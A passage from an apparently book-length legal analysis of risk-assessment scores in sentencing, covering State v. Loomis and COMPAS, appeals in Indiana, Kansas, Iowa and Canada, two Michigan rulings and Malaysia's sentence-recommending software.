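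Bradley cited mixed evidence on COMPAS's accuracy. New York had found it satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison department found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study for the same department called it reliable. Nobody had completed a study of Wisconsin defendants. Bradley wrote that the court was in no position to judge the science. She also declined to consider whether COMPAS would meet the standard for expert evidence at trial, because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Rosenberg had contrasted sentencing with Wisconsin hearings on the commitment of sex offenders, where the state's experts explained the risk tools they had used and the defence could cross-examine them.

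### Group data and an individual sentence

Wisconsin law requires judges to fit the sentence to the individual. Loomis's second argument was that a sentence based on a COMPAS score instead punished him for resembling other people who had reoffended. Thompson compared the scores to car insurance, in which a teenage boy with poor grades pays more because of how other teenage boys drive.

Bradley accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures on supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. Bradley wrote that it would raise a due process problem if the score alone decided a sentence. When the score is one factor among several, however, it gives the judge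 more information, and the judge can disagree with it. The department expected its own staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

This part of the opinion is more convincing than the part about secrecy. Thompson had said that using COMPAS was like skipping a trial on the grounds that 95% of the people who go to trial are found guilty. But a trial is about a past event, and there is usually evidence of what the defendant did, while there can be no such evidence of a future crime. A judge who predicts one from experience is also comparing the defendant with other people, only less systematically.

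The weakness is Bradley's assumption that judges will know when to disagree with the score. If a defendant has been off drugs for a year, the judge should adjust for this only if the score doesn't already include it, because otherwise the same fact would count twice. With the PSA, a judge can look up whether the score includes it.

### Gender

In *State v. Harris* (2010), the same court had held that basing a sentence on gender violates due process. Loomis argued that COMPAS had brought gender into his sentence because he believed the formula counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that the corrections department used the same assessment for everybody and then ranked each person against others of the same gender.

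These two methods would have had opposite effects on his scores. Suppose a man's raw total is higher than those of 74% of all offenders but only 68% of men, because men tend to have higher totals. He gets an 8, which is high, if he is ranked against all offenders, but a 7, which is medium, if he is ranked against men. If the state was right, taking account of gender may have helped Loomis.

Bradley did not decide which side was right. She held that using gender makes the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. This reasoning supports the method Loomis described but not the one the state described. If women reoffend less often than men with the same total, ranking women only against other women gives them higher scores than those men despite their lower risk. A judge who assumed "high" meant the same risk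 for everyone would overestimate the danger from a woman, and the same error appeared in Broward County's data.

She also answered that Loomis had not proved, by clear and convincing evidence, that Horne actually relied on gender. But if gender affected the sentence, it probably did so through the score, and only Northpointe knew how gender affected the score. Loomis had not raised equal protection, the constitutional guarantee most often used against laws that treat men and women differently, so the opinion leaves that question open.

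### What a judge may do with the scores

The Wisconsin Supreme Court set these limits:

| Decision | May the judge use a COMPAS score? |
|---|---|
| Moving a low-risk offender from prison to an alternative | Yes, as one factor |
| Whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community | Yes, but the score may not settle it |
| Conditions of supervision and responses to violations | Yes, as one factor |
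| Whether to incarcerate the offender | No |
| How severe the sentence should be | No |

The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must list the limits and include five warnings:

- Northpointe has kept secret how COMPAS weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores use group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
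- Some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant checking as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Bradley expected the warnings to change as new research appeared. A completed Wisconsin study, for example, would replace part of the fourth.

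Two of the limits are hard to separate. A judge may consider the score when asking whether someone can live safely in the community but not when deciding whether to incarcerate. For a defendant who will get either probation or prison, the answer to the first question largely determines the decision about incarceration. In Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, republished from ProPublica, the law professor Christopher Slobogin similarly objected that, other things being equal, a high score will make a person much less likely to avoid incarceration.

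The court approved of Horne's use of high scores as a reason for refusing probation, even though parts of its opinion suggest that scores should only keep people out of prison, particularly the permission to divert low-risk offenders. The limits would make more sense if they worked that way. Virginia's legislature also meant its score only to reduce punishment, but sentences there rose for the people with the highest scores.

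Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but worried that the opinion used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it for the sentence. Abrahamson joined Bradley's opinion but would also have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. That would give an appeal court something to review, but judges would struggle to discuss the strengths of a formula that the seven justices had not understood.

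The court left in place an earlier decision, *State v. Samsa* (2015), in which the defendant wanted the judge to follow a COMPAS assessment that rated him a low risk. The judge refused, and the court of appeals upheld the refusal, calling COMPAS "merely one tool available" and allowing judges to accept some parts of an assessment and reject others. Under the two decisions, a defendant cannot keep a high score out of the hearing or make the judge follow a low one.

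### "Exactly the same" without the score

Bradley concluded that Horne had given the scores "little or no weight". She relied on his later statement and on the sentencing transcript, which contained his other reasons. Loomis's lawyer had also conceded at oral argument that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

Rosenberg had argued that the later statement proved little. In *State v. Travis* (2013), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered a new sentence for a man whose judge wrongly believed that a minimum term applied. The court held that the test is whether the judge gave the information explicit attention, so that it formed part of the basis for the sentence, and that a judge's later denial of having relied on it is not conclusive. Horne had named the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation.

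Bradley's opinion cites *Travis* for other points but does not discuss this one. She could have distinguished the case because *Travis* involved information that everyone knew was false, and Loomis had not shown that his scores were false. That distinction would be legally sound, but the court would again be faulting Loomis for not finding errors in a formula he was not allowed to see.

Letting a score only confirm a decision raises a further difficulty. Two judges might both refuse probation if they think the chance of failure is above 50%. One estimates it at 80% from the criminal record and 85% after seeing a high score. The other's estimate rises from 45% to 55%. The score changes only the second judge's decision. Yet both can honestly say that it reinforced their concerns and list the crime and the record as independent reasons.

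Horne was probably more like the first judge, given Loomis's 12 arrests and repeated failures on supervision. But the scores were in the file before he passed sentence, so he could not know what he would have decided without them. Probably few of the judges in the experiment by Skeem and her co-authors could have said how much the risk information had changed their decisions.

In the court's defence, the duty to give independent reasons ensures that no sentence rests on a score alone. A score that confirms a judge's view can also be useful even when it doesn't change the sentence, and it may openly affect the conditions of supervision. But the duty does little to limit how much a score can influence a sentence within the legal range. The maximum was seventeen and a half years, and the same criminal record could have supported a sentence of four years or eight.

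### Whether warnings work

A 2017 *Harvard Law Review* comment, *State v. Loomis*, criticised the decision and argued that the warnings would probably not make judges more sceptical. The warnings mention criticisms of COMPAS without naming the studies or indicating how serious the criticisms are, so a judge cannot tell whether to discount a score slightly or ignore it. Judges also work in a system that encourages them to use such tools, and they may be subject to anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it, even when they know the number is weak.

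Loomis's own case supports the criticism. His presentence report already contained the warning against using scores to decide whether to incarcerate someone or how severe a sentence should be. Horne had read the report but had apparently learned something different in training, and he cited the scores when refusing probation.

The comment is less persuasive where it cites research suggesting that people seldom go against an algorithm. Bail judges in Kentucky, Utah and New York have rejected lenient advice in large numbers. Anchoring is more plausible when the score is high, as Loomis's scores were. The comment favoured excluding tools with secret methods, or restricting their use until more studies were available. Under the first remedy, Loomis would have won his case and judges could still have used instruments like the PSA.

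### The shooting that no jury considered

Loomis also complained about the three read-in charges. At the plea hearing, Horne said he would treat Loomis as having been involved in the shooting because the charges were read in. He also said he could not consider them at all if the state had dismissed them outright. Both statements were wrong under *State v. Frey* (2012), which lets a judge consider even uncharged and unproven offences but does not require the judge to assume they happened. Horne took a break, read *Frey*, and explained to Loomis that the charges could lead to a longer sentence within the maximum. Loomis went ahead with his plea.

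At sentencing, Horne still said he was treating Loomis as present in the car "given the fact that the shooting related charges are being read in". He later explained that he had weighed both accounts and found the prosecution's more consistent with the facts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this explanation and found no error.

Some evidence supported the defence. Testing excluded Loomis as a source of the DNA on the gun, and police found no gunpowder residue on him. They found a shotgun cartridge on the passenger seat, which Rosenberg thought suggested that the seat was empty and that Vang had fired across it while driving. None of this proves that Loomis was elsewhere, and the defence submitted much of it only after sentencing.

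The shooting probably mattered more to the sentence than COMPAS did. Horne called the crime extremely serious and noted that the shooting might have killed somebody, although Loomis had pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. When he said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, he was relying partly on a disputed event that no jury had considered. Defendants generally have more to fear from such disputed facts than from a risk score, and Wisconsin law gives them only a limited opportunity to contest either at sentencing.

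### The federal government's advice

Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and in March 2017 the Court invited the federal government to give its opinion. In *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, Wall, Blanco and colleagues advised the justices to refuse. They thought risk scores at sentencing raised new constitutional questions that might deserve a hearing one day, but that this case was unsuitable because the Wisconsin court had approved only narrow uses of the scores and had never established how COMPAS treats gender. They added that any error was probably harmless, so Loomis would probably have gained nothing by winning.

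On secrecy, the government argued that *Gardner* might not apply outside death penalty cases, because Justice White's controlling opinion rested on the ban on cruel and unusual punishment. It also pointed out that federal judges may receive a confidential recommendation from a probation officer, provided that the defendant has seen the facts behind it. The comparison is imperfect because a judge can test an officer's opinion against those facts, but nobody can test a COMPAS score that way without knowing the weights.

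Wall and colleagues conceded, however, that a secret method might contain "a flawed actuarial approach that a defendant cannot effectively counter" with other evidence, and noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided the problem by using public tools. They also said that a secret score might violate due process if the defendant could not see the facts that went into it, or if the score helped to set a presumptive prison term.

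The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 26 June 2017. That was not a ruling on the merits, so it did not endorse Bradley's reasoning or stop other defendants from raising the same questions.

Under the Wisconsin decision, a later defendant has the best chance on appeal if the presentence report left out the warnings, if the judge openly used a score to lengthen the sentence, or if the judge gave no reasons independent of the score. A judge can avoid the last two problems by discussing the crime and the criminal record first, then mentioning that the COMPAS score is consistent with them. Horne described his reasoning in much the same way after Loomis challenged it.

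## Appeals in Indiana, Iowa, Kansas and Canada

Indiana's highest court approved the use of risk scores at sentencing six years before the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided Loomis's case. Appeals in Iowa, Kansas and Canada have since depended on narrower matters, such as whether a lawyer objected in time and which documents the defence received.

### Indiana: a score that is neither aggravating nor mitigating

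Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted being a habitual offender. The county probation department had assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), which covers criminal history, work, family, friends and leisure. He scored 41, in the "High Risk/Needs" category, and a separate questionnaire indicated a high probability of substance dependence. The judge mentioned both results twice at the hearing and imposed six years, two of them suspended.

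In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. Justice Dickson wrote that a score is neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance and should not determine the total length of a sentence. A judge may use it to decide how the person serves the sentence, including whether to suspend part of it and what treatment to order. One reason for this limit is that many LSI-R items depend on the officer's opinion, such as how much some part of a person's life needs to improve, and the judge may see the same evidence differently. The instrument's manual states that it "was never designed to assist in establishing the just penalty".

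Under the same rule, a low score is not a mitigating circumstance. In *J.S. v. State* (2010), published by the Indiana Office of Court Services, a man appealing convictions for child molesting complained that the trial judge had not treated his relatively low LSI-R score as mitigating. The court considered his case together with Malenchik's and announced the rule that day.

Distinguishing the length of a sentence from the way a person serves it protects defendants less than it appears to. Malenchik's sentence was six years with two suspended, so he faced up to four in prison. If a high score had persuaded the judge to suspend only one year, he would have faced up to five in prison under the same six-year sentence. Wisconsin later told judges not to use COMPAS to decide whether to incarcerate someone, but Indiana expressly lets them consult a score when deciding whether to suspend all of a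 sentence.

A breach of the rule would also be hard to prove. Malenchik's judge had mentioned a risk of reoffending "which is quite high according to the LSIR and the SASSI" (the SASSI is the substance questionnaire). But the court reporter had left out the punctuation, and Dickson could not tell whether the words after "quite high" belonged to the next sentence, which was about treatment. The scores may have helped to show that Malenchik was dangerous, or they may only have helped the judge to plan his rehabilitation. Dickson upheld the sentence anyway, because the judge had also relied on Malenchik's record, his dishonesty and his being on probation at the time of the offence. New Jersey's highest court, by contrast, sent back the case of Jonathan Mercedes because it was unsure what had influenced the judge who released him.

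Malenchik had also objected that the LSI-R counts family troubles and economic status. Dickson replied that Indiana law already requires presentence reports to cover them. That requirement explains why a judge may know that a defendant is poor, but not why poverty should worsen the defendant's risk label. For that, Dickson relied on research showing that tools built on such facts predict reoffending.

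The last complaint was that defence lawyers do not get the LSI-R scoring sheets before the hearing. Dickson thought it was enough for them to receive the presentence report with the results, since they can then present contrary evidence or challenge how the officer carried out the assessment. Both are difficult without knowing which answers the officer wrote down.

### Kansas: access to the completed assessment

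John Walls, a Kansas defendant, won an appeal on this last point, also involving the LSI-R. He had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat, and the state's guidelines called for probation. He scored as high risk on the LSI-R, which allowed the judge to place him under a community corrections programme instead of ordinary court officers. Kansas law reserves those programmes for people who score as moderate risk or above.

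Walls's lawyer said the rating did not fit a man with no violent record and no alcohol or drug problem, and asked for the completed assessment. The defence got the cover page, which showed only numbers under general headings, and the judge refused to order the release of the rest. A Kansas statute entitles the defence to the presentence report and "other diagnostic reports", but the judge reasoned that the assessment was not a diagnostic report because only a medical professional can make a diagnosis.

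In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated the sentence. Under a state court rule, an LSI-R completed before sentencing is part of the presentence investigation, so the defence was entitled to every question, every answer and the points for each. The judge misread the statute, which was an error of law and therefore an abuse of discretion. His refusal to disclose these details also violated due process, because the law made the choice of supervision depend on the score and Walls could not test whether the score was right.

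Kansas does not allow appeals against a felony sentence that falls within the guidelines or that a judge has approved as part of a plea agreement, and Walls's sentence met both conditions. The court held that it could still hear the appeal because Walls was challenging how the judge had set the conditions of probation rather than the probation itself. A similar challenge would be harder in Virginia, where the statute bars appeals over the guidelines procedure.

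Walls won a new sentencing hearing with access to the assessment, though the next judge might well choose the same supervision. He did not have to show that any answer was wrong, which he could hardly have done after seeing only the cover page. He would see more than Loomis, who received the questions and answers on his COMPAS form but not the points. However, the order excluded proprietary material, which Walls had not requested, and the court did not define the term. The decision is unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

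The results in Indiana and Kansas differ partly because the states' statutes differ. Walls's judge also needed a score of moderate or above to order community corrections, whereas Malenchik's judge could have imposed the same sentence without a score. The due process argument for access is strongest where a statute makes a consequence depend on the score.

### Iowa: when nobody objects at sentencing

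Walls's lawyer had asked for the assessment before the judge passed sentence. In three Iowa cases, the defence lawyers did not object to the risk scores at that stage, so their clients' due process claims failed on appeal.

Montez Guise pleaded guilty to burglary after breaking into his former girlfriend's flat. The prosecution agreed to recommend a suspended ten-year sentence. The presentence report had one sentence about the Iowa Risk Revised, a risk assessment tool whose result indicated that officers should supervise him "at an intensive level". According to the Iowa Court of Appeals opinion, the judge told Guise that this was his risk level and that "for that reason, I'm not accepting the plea agreement". The judge sentenced him to up to ten years in prison.

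Advice about close supervision is a strange reason for refusing probation. The judge may have had better reasons, because after pleading guilty Guise had missed a probation appointment, violated a no-contact order and resisted arrest.

The other defendant, Sean Gordon, had pleaded guilty to sexually abusing a 14-year-old. His reports included scores from two tools for sex offenders, STATIC-99R and SOTIPS. His lawyer made no general objection to the reports, according to Midpage, a legal research service. Gordon was also sentenced to up to ten years.

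The Iowa Court of Appeals set aside both sentences on the ground that no legislation authorised judges to use such tools. The vote in Gordon's case was 5 to 4, according to the Charles City Press report *Iowa Supreme Court affirms Charles City man's rape sentence*. The Iowa Supreme Court restored both sentences on 14 December 2018. In *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), it pointed out that Guise had never made the argument on which he had won. He had argued instead that the score violated due process, but he had lost the right to raise that argument by telling the sentencing judge that the report was reliable apart from one small correction. The court applied the same rule to Gordon.

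Both men also argued that their lawyers, by failing to object, had denied them the competent defence the Constitution guarantees. The court could not decide this either, because nothing in the record explained how the tools worked. The defendants would have to start separate proceedings and present evidence there. A lawyer's failure to object leaves the appeal court without the evidence about the tool that it needs to tell whether the failure mattered.

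Justice Appel agreed with the result in *Guise* and explained why the lawyer's silence might have been reasonable. The prosecution was recommending a suspended sentence and the report mentioned risk only in passing, so the lawyer may have concluded "the less said the better". But Appel thought any competent lawyer in 2017 should have known the main criticisms of risk scores. He compared bare risk labels with the FBI's bullet-matching evidence, which experts had presented for over a decade, often without explaining how little a match meant.

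In *State v. Headley* (2019), the Iowa Supreme Court again refused to consider due process, but it did decide whether Iowa law lets judges use risk scores at all. Evan Headley's lawyer had told the sentencing judge that the defence had no corrections to a report that put Headley in the high category for future violence. The court could still rule on the scores because a defendant can raise an improper sentencing factor for the first time on appeal if the court needs no further evidence to decide the issue. Iowa judges must examine "all pertinent information", and the court used a dictionary definition of "pertinent": having some connection with the matter under discussion. The tools appeared "on their face" to predict future conduct, so the court held that the judge had not abused his discretion by considering them.

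The ruling is narrow. A tool that did no better than guessing could produce the same label, "high category for future violence", and look just as pertinent on its face. The court had no evidence on whether the score was connected with reoffending. Headley did win on another point, because the trial court had charged him $14,228.80 in costs and jail fees without first finding out whether he could reasonably pay, and the appeal court could see that mistake in the record.

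### More recent appeals in Iowa

Demetrias Martin, convicted of first-degree robbery, had notice that he would receive a risk score for his resentencing. According to the court's opinion, the prosecution asked for the "validated risk assessment" that an Iowa statute on minimum terms now calls for. The tool rated him a high risk for violent reoffending. Martin argued that the judge should not have relied on this rating without any information about how the tool had reached it, according to Justia's *Iowa Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*.

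The Iowa Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Iowa v. Martin* (2024), holding that a judge does not abuse their discretion by considering a score if the defendant knew about it and presented no evidence of "some actual unsoundness" in it. So the defence has to object and also find a flaw, which will usually require an expert, a validation study or at least the completed form. Many defendants with appointed lawyers will struggle to obtain an expert or a validation study before sentencing.

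Iowa's lower courts have continued to hear such cases. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2025) upheld the sentence of Ryan Allen, who complained that his assessment counted his unemployment before prison although he now had a prison job. Whether that job should have changed the assessment's answer on employment depends on how the tool's designers defined employment when they set its weight, as the Dutch inspectorate's findings about OxRec show.

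Judges can also err by not recognising that they may consider the risk information in a defendant's report. In *Sean Ryan Sheets v. State of Iowa* (2025), the Iowa Court of Appeals vacated the sentences of a man who had argued that his judge made this mistake. The argument is useful to a defendant with a low risk score.

### Canada: a duty to check the tools

Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and has been serving two life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder in 1984. The Correctional Service of Canada assessed him with tools for estimating psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. It considered the results, among other factors, when it set his security classification, refused him escorted trips outside prison, and decided whether to recommend parole. Ewert challenged five of these tools because researchers had developed and tested them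 mostly on non-Indigenous people.

He first complained in April 2000. The service admitted it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his complaint, saying a review was under way. Federal courts then dismissed his first case, partly because that review was unfinished. When his second case went to trial in 2015, there was still no evidence that the service had completed the review.

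Canadian law requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, testified that the tools were probably less reliable for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or profound. The Federal Court of Appeal ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results.

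In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held by seven votes to two that Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, did not need to prove that five risk-assessment tools were biased against Indigenous prisoners. He had to show that the Correctional Service had breached its duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate. Justice Wagner wrote for the majority that the service had known of credible doubts about the tools since 2000 and that research was feasible. It had stopped using other tools for Indigenous prisoners after studying them, but had done nothing to check these five. The government argued that a risk score cannot be "accurate" or "inaccurate" but only predict well or badly. Wagner answered that the duty would then mean relying on scores that predict well. He added that a biased tool might also underestimate risk and so endanger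 the public.

If the service wants to keep using the tools, it must at least study whether and how far they work differently for Indigenous prisoners. What it must do next depends on the results. If a tool ranks these prisoners correctly but rates all of them too high, it might need only an adjustment, like the one OxRec's developers made for Dutch offenders. The service would probably have to stop using a tool that could not rank them at all.

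Ewert's constitutional claims required more evidence than his statutory claim, and they failed for lack of it. To show that the tools were arbitrary, he had to prove that using them for Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection with predicting risk, and Hart's testimony did not establish this. His equality claim failed because no evidence showed that the tools actually overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk.

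The court also granted only limited relief. It declared that the service had broken the law, but the declaration did not invalidate any decision about Ewert's security level or parole, and he would have to challenge each one separately. The court did not restore the trial judge's order barring the service from using the results against him. Justices Rowe and Côté, who dissented on the statute, would have denied him all relief. They thought the accuracy duty covered only record-keeping, such as noting test scores correctly.

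The decision is often relevant to arguments about sentencing, but the court did not rule on how a sentencing judge may use a risk score. The duty of accuracy applies to the prison service, not the courts, and Ewert was not appealing his life sentences. Wagner discussed sentencing law only to show that Parliament had recognised the unequal treatment of Indigenous people elsewhere in the justice system. A defence lawyer could cite the evidence about the five tools to persuade a judge to give a score little weight, but would need some other legal rule to have the score excluded.

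### The burden of proof and the relief

| Appellant | What the appellant needed to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malenchik | The judge used the score as an aggravating factor | Sentence upheld |
| Gordon and Guise | The defence objected at sentencing | Sentences upheld; separate proceedings possible |
| Headley | Iowa law does not let judges consider such tools | Prison sentence upheld |
| Martin | The tool had an actual flaw | Sentence upheld |
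| Walls | The judge wrongly withheld the completed assessment | New sentencing, with access |
| Ewert | The prison service ignored credible doubts about its tools | Declaration only |

Walls and Ewert won without proving that a score was wrong, because each relied on a statute that imposed a duty on someone else. Walls gained more because the breach occurred in his own sentencing hearing, and the court could order a new hearing. Ewert had shown a general failure that may not have affected any particular decision about him.

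Iowa's demand for a "validated" assessment differs from the Canadian duty because the Iowa Supreme Court still expected Martin to produce evidence of a flaw, whereas the Canadian prison service had to investigate once it had good reason for doubt. The Canadian approach seems fairer when the agency has the data and the defendant does not, though it would be poorly suited to a tool that several good local studies had already tested.

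### Two Michigan rulings on judges' reasoning

The Michigan Court of Appeals decided two cases in spring 2026 that did not involve risk scores but could help a lawyer challenge one.

In the first case, *People v. Canales* (2026), the defendant had won an earlier appeal because of mistakes in his presentence report. A different judge then resentenced him to 50 to 75 years for torture, with shorter terms for other crimes. According to the State Bar of Michigan's summary, this judge answered several defence arguments by saying that the court was respecting the previous judge's decisions, without discussing the evidence. The appeal court held that the judge had failed to exercise discretion and ordered another resentencing. One of the three appeal judges dissented in part.

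A lawyer could argue that if a judge may not simply defer to another judge, who at least knew the case, deferring to a formula is worse. The analogy is weak in most cases, because Canales's judge openly said whose decisions the court was following, while a judge who follows a score automatically will seldom admit it. Prosecutors could also still ask for the same sentence at Canales's next hearing.

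*Canales* also shows that a scoring error may matter little. Both sides agreed that the judge had wrongly added ten points to the guidelines score for psychological injury to a victim. The court corrected the score, but the recommended range stayed the same. A wrong answer on a risk form might likewise leave the defendant in the same risk band.

In the other case, family members of a shooting victim told the judge that Robinson had women working for him as prostitutes, had shot the victim eight times, and had shot him while he was on the ground. The record supported none of this. The judge said hearing from the victim's mother and stepfather had affected the decision, and imposed 35 to 70 years for each of two crimes, assault with intent to murder and illegal possession of a gun. The guidelines recommended a minimum of one to four years for the gun charge. The appeal court sent the case back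 because the judge had not said which statements mattered or whether the false ones had influenced the sentence, according to the State Bar of Michigan's summary of *People v. Robinson* (2026).

The closest parallel is a risk form with a false answer, such as another person's conviction. If the judge cites the resulting score without explaining its effect, a lawyer could argue under *Robinson* that the judge, rather than the defendant, should have to clear up the uncertainty. That argument would have helped Malenchik, whose transcript was ambiguous, if his form had contained a mistake.

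As with *Townsend v. Burke*, the analogy is much weaker if every answer is correct and the complaint is about the formula. Robinson's judge also indicated that the family's statements changed the outcome, while Loomis's judge insisted that the scores had not.

*Robinson* also differs from the Iowa cases on the failure to object. The Michigan court found Robinson's lawyer ineffective for not objecting to the gun sentence. It could do so on the existing record because it could compare 35 years with the guidelines range. Guise's record had no similar standard for assessing the words "intensive level".

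## Malaysia: software that recommends a sentence

Since 2020, judges in Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, have had software that recommends a sentence. Unlike Michigan's guidelines range, the recommendation is based on the sentences courts previously gave similar defendants, not on a legislature's or commission's judgment of what the range should be.

### How the program works

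Sarawak Information Systems, a state government company, developed the program with the judiciary. According to Bernama's *Artificial intelligence to be introduced in Kota Kinabalu courts* (2020), the program would start with drug possession and rape. The Chief Judge of Sabah and Sarawak, Abang Iskandar, later told Liew that the courts chose these offences because they had so much data on them (*How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*). Sabah used the program for drug possession and Sarawak for rape and sexual assault.

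The designers used sentences from 2014 to 2019. *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (Chandran, 2022) reports that the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy think tank, studied the program in 2020 and thought this period "somewhat limited". The institute welcomed the company's decision to remove race from the calculation but did not think this made the system perfect.

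For a drug case, the magistrate enters the weight of the drug and the defendant's age, occupation, marital status and previous convictions. The list Abang Iskandar gave in an interview also includes nationality and gender, and it has past acquittals instead of convictions. That may be a mistake. If it isn't, an acquittal could affect a person's next sentence. The judge in *Townsend v. Burke* erred partly by holding charges that had ended in acquittal against the defendant.

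The program then recommends a sentence and displays a percentage beside it.

### Two drug cases in one morning

Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun first used the program on 19 February 2020 in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of Sabah, while the Chief Justice of Malaysia watched. The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders* describes the hearing of Christopher Divingson Moinol, an unemployed 26-year-old who pleaded guilty to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine. The maximum sentence was five years in prison and a fine of RM100,000. His lawyer, Hamid Ismail, asked for a good behaviour bond, and the prosecutor asked for prison because the offence was so common in Sabah.

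Kakayun then entered Christopher's details on a screen that everyone could see. The program recommended nine months in prison, "based on a higher estimated probability of 52.56%". Kakayun asked Christopher whether he still wished to plead guilty, invited both lawyers to comment on the recommendation, and imposed nine months.

The other defendant, Denis P. Modili, had 0.01 grams. The program recommended 10 months, with a percentage of 54.31%. Hamid objected that using it "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing", according to Gempak. The defence also argued that it violated the constitutional guarantees of personal liberty and equality, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Malaysian Legal System* (Daud, 2022). Kakayun treated the recommendation as a guideline and gave Denis 12 months, partly because the area had a very high number of drug cases.

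Denis appealed the next day. The High Court cut the sentence to six months without giving reasons or addressing the constitutional argument. It is therefore unclear whether the court thought the program too harsh, the magistrate too harsh, or Denis's circumstances unusual.

Both lawyers had seen the recommendation and could respond to it, but they had little information about how the program had reached it. Christopher had 16 times as much methamphetamine as Denis, yet the program recommended a sentence one month shorter for him. Perhaps Denis had a worse record, but the screen did not show how much each fact had counted or which past cases the program had treated as similar.

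Abang Iskandar's predecessor, David Wong, had promised to disclose the algorithm, according to The Sun's *AI apps to assists judges in giving out prison sentences*. But when Khong and Ho (2022) wrote about Denis's case in *Artificial Intelligence in Malaysian Courts*, they had to infer from the judgment what the program might consist of.

### What 52.56% might mean

Khong and Ho discuss logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an outcome, and linear regression, which predicts an amount. A program could use logistic regression to choose between prison and a fine, and linear regression to set the length of the prison term. This would fit Daud's account, in which the program compares the percentages for a fine and for imprisonment and recommends whichever is higher.

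If that is how it works, the software estimated a 52.56% chance that a court would have sent someone like Christopher to prison and a 47.44% chance of a fine. Out of 40 similar defendants, about 21 would have gone to prison and 19 would have been fined. A magistrate who saw those figures might have been more open to a non-custodial sentence than one who saw "nine months".

The percentage could also have been the estimated chance of a nine-month term rather than any other sentence, which would make the recommendation much stronger. Either way, it describes only what courts tend to do, not the chance that nine months is the right sentence.

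### Checking a predicted sentence

In 2025, the former Federal Court judge Harmindar Singh Dhaliwal said that AI affecting people's rights needs rigorous testing before anyone uses it (Bernama, *AI Must Remain As An Assistive Tool, Not Decision Maker*, 2025). It is hard to say how to test a program that recommends sentences. Researchers can check an estimated 20% chance of rearrest by counting later arrests, but nothing that happens after a nine-month sentence shows that nine months was correct. Developers can check only whether the program reproduces the sentences judges have already given.

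Every sentenced defendant has a sentence on record, so designers of sentencing software do not face the selective labels problem in the same form as designers of bail scores do.

*ChJGBench* (2026), a set of tests for programs that write Chinese court judgments, shows how such checking works. It marks a predicted fine by how close it comes to the real one:

score = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

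where *a* is the predicted fine and *b* is the fine the court imposed. A Malaysian case can illustrate the formula. In 2021 a magistrate in Kuala Lumpur sentenced Adrian Kheung Peng Yin for voluntarily causing hurt. The program recommended a fine of RM800 to RM1,000, and the magistrate imposed RM1,800. A prediction of RM900 would score 0.5. The score would be just as low if the magistrate had been far too severe, because the formula takes the court's fine as the right answer.

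The program's recommendation in Denis's case would be hard to score because the two courts imposed different sentences. The program recommended ten months, which was two months away from the magistrate's sentence and four months away from the High Court's. *JPO* (2026), which presents a method for training programs to predict criminal judgments, acknowledges this limit. It describes its check on predicted sentences as a signal of statistical plausibility, not a "normative sentencing model" (a model of what the sentence ought to be).

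Recommendations based on past sentences also reflect past disagreement between judges. Suppose two magistrates have each sentenced 50 similar defendants, one always to six months and the other always to 12. A program that recommends the average will suggest nine months, which neither magistrate thought right. If the milder magistrate had handled 80 of the 100 cases, the recommendation would be 7.2 months, solely because the cases were divided differently.

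A program can also score higher for accuracy by copying past bias. If magistrates used to jail unemployed people more readily than others for the same offence, a program that copied this habit would predict past sentences better than one that ignored it. Removing race from the data offers limited protection while occupation, marital status and nationality remain.

Researchers can use this copying to study regional differences in sentencing. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a method called LInCo, which trains a separate model on the criminal cases of each Chinese region and gives all the models the same test cases. The differences between their predicted sentences are used to estimate how much a sentence depends on where the court is. LInCo's designers first tested it on artificial data in which they had raised or lowered sentences by a known factor. The method needs models that learn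 local habits, including bad ones, which is a reason to be wary of using such a model to advise a judge.

The problem can grow over time if magistrates follow the recommendations and their sentences go into the database, because the next version of the program will be trained partly on sentences that the program influenced. Its measured accuracy would rise even if the sentences had become no fairer.

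### Extension to the rest of Malaysia

In July 2021 the office of the Federal Court's Chief Registrar announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia would use the program too. Mohanakrishnan (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in M’sian courts sends shivers*, gives the schedule:

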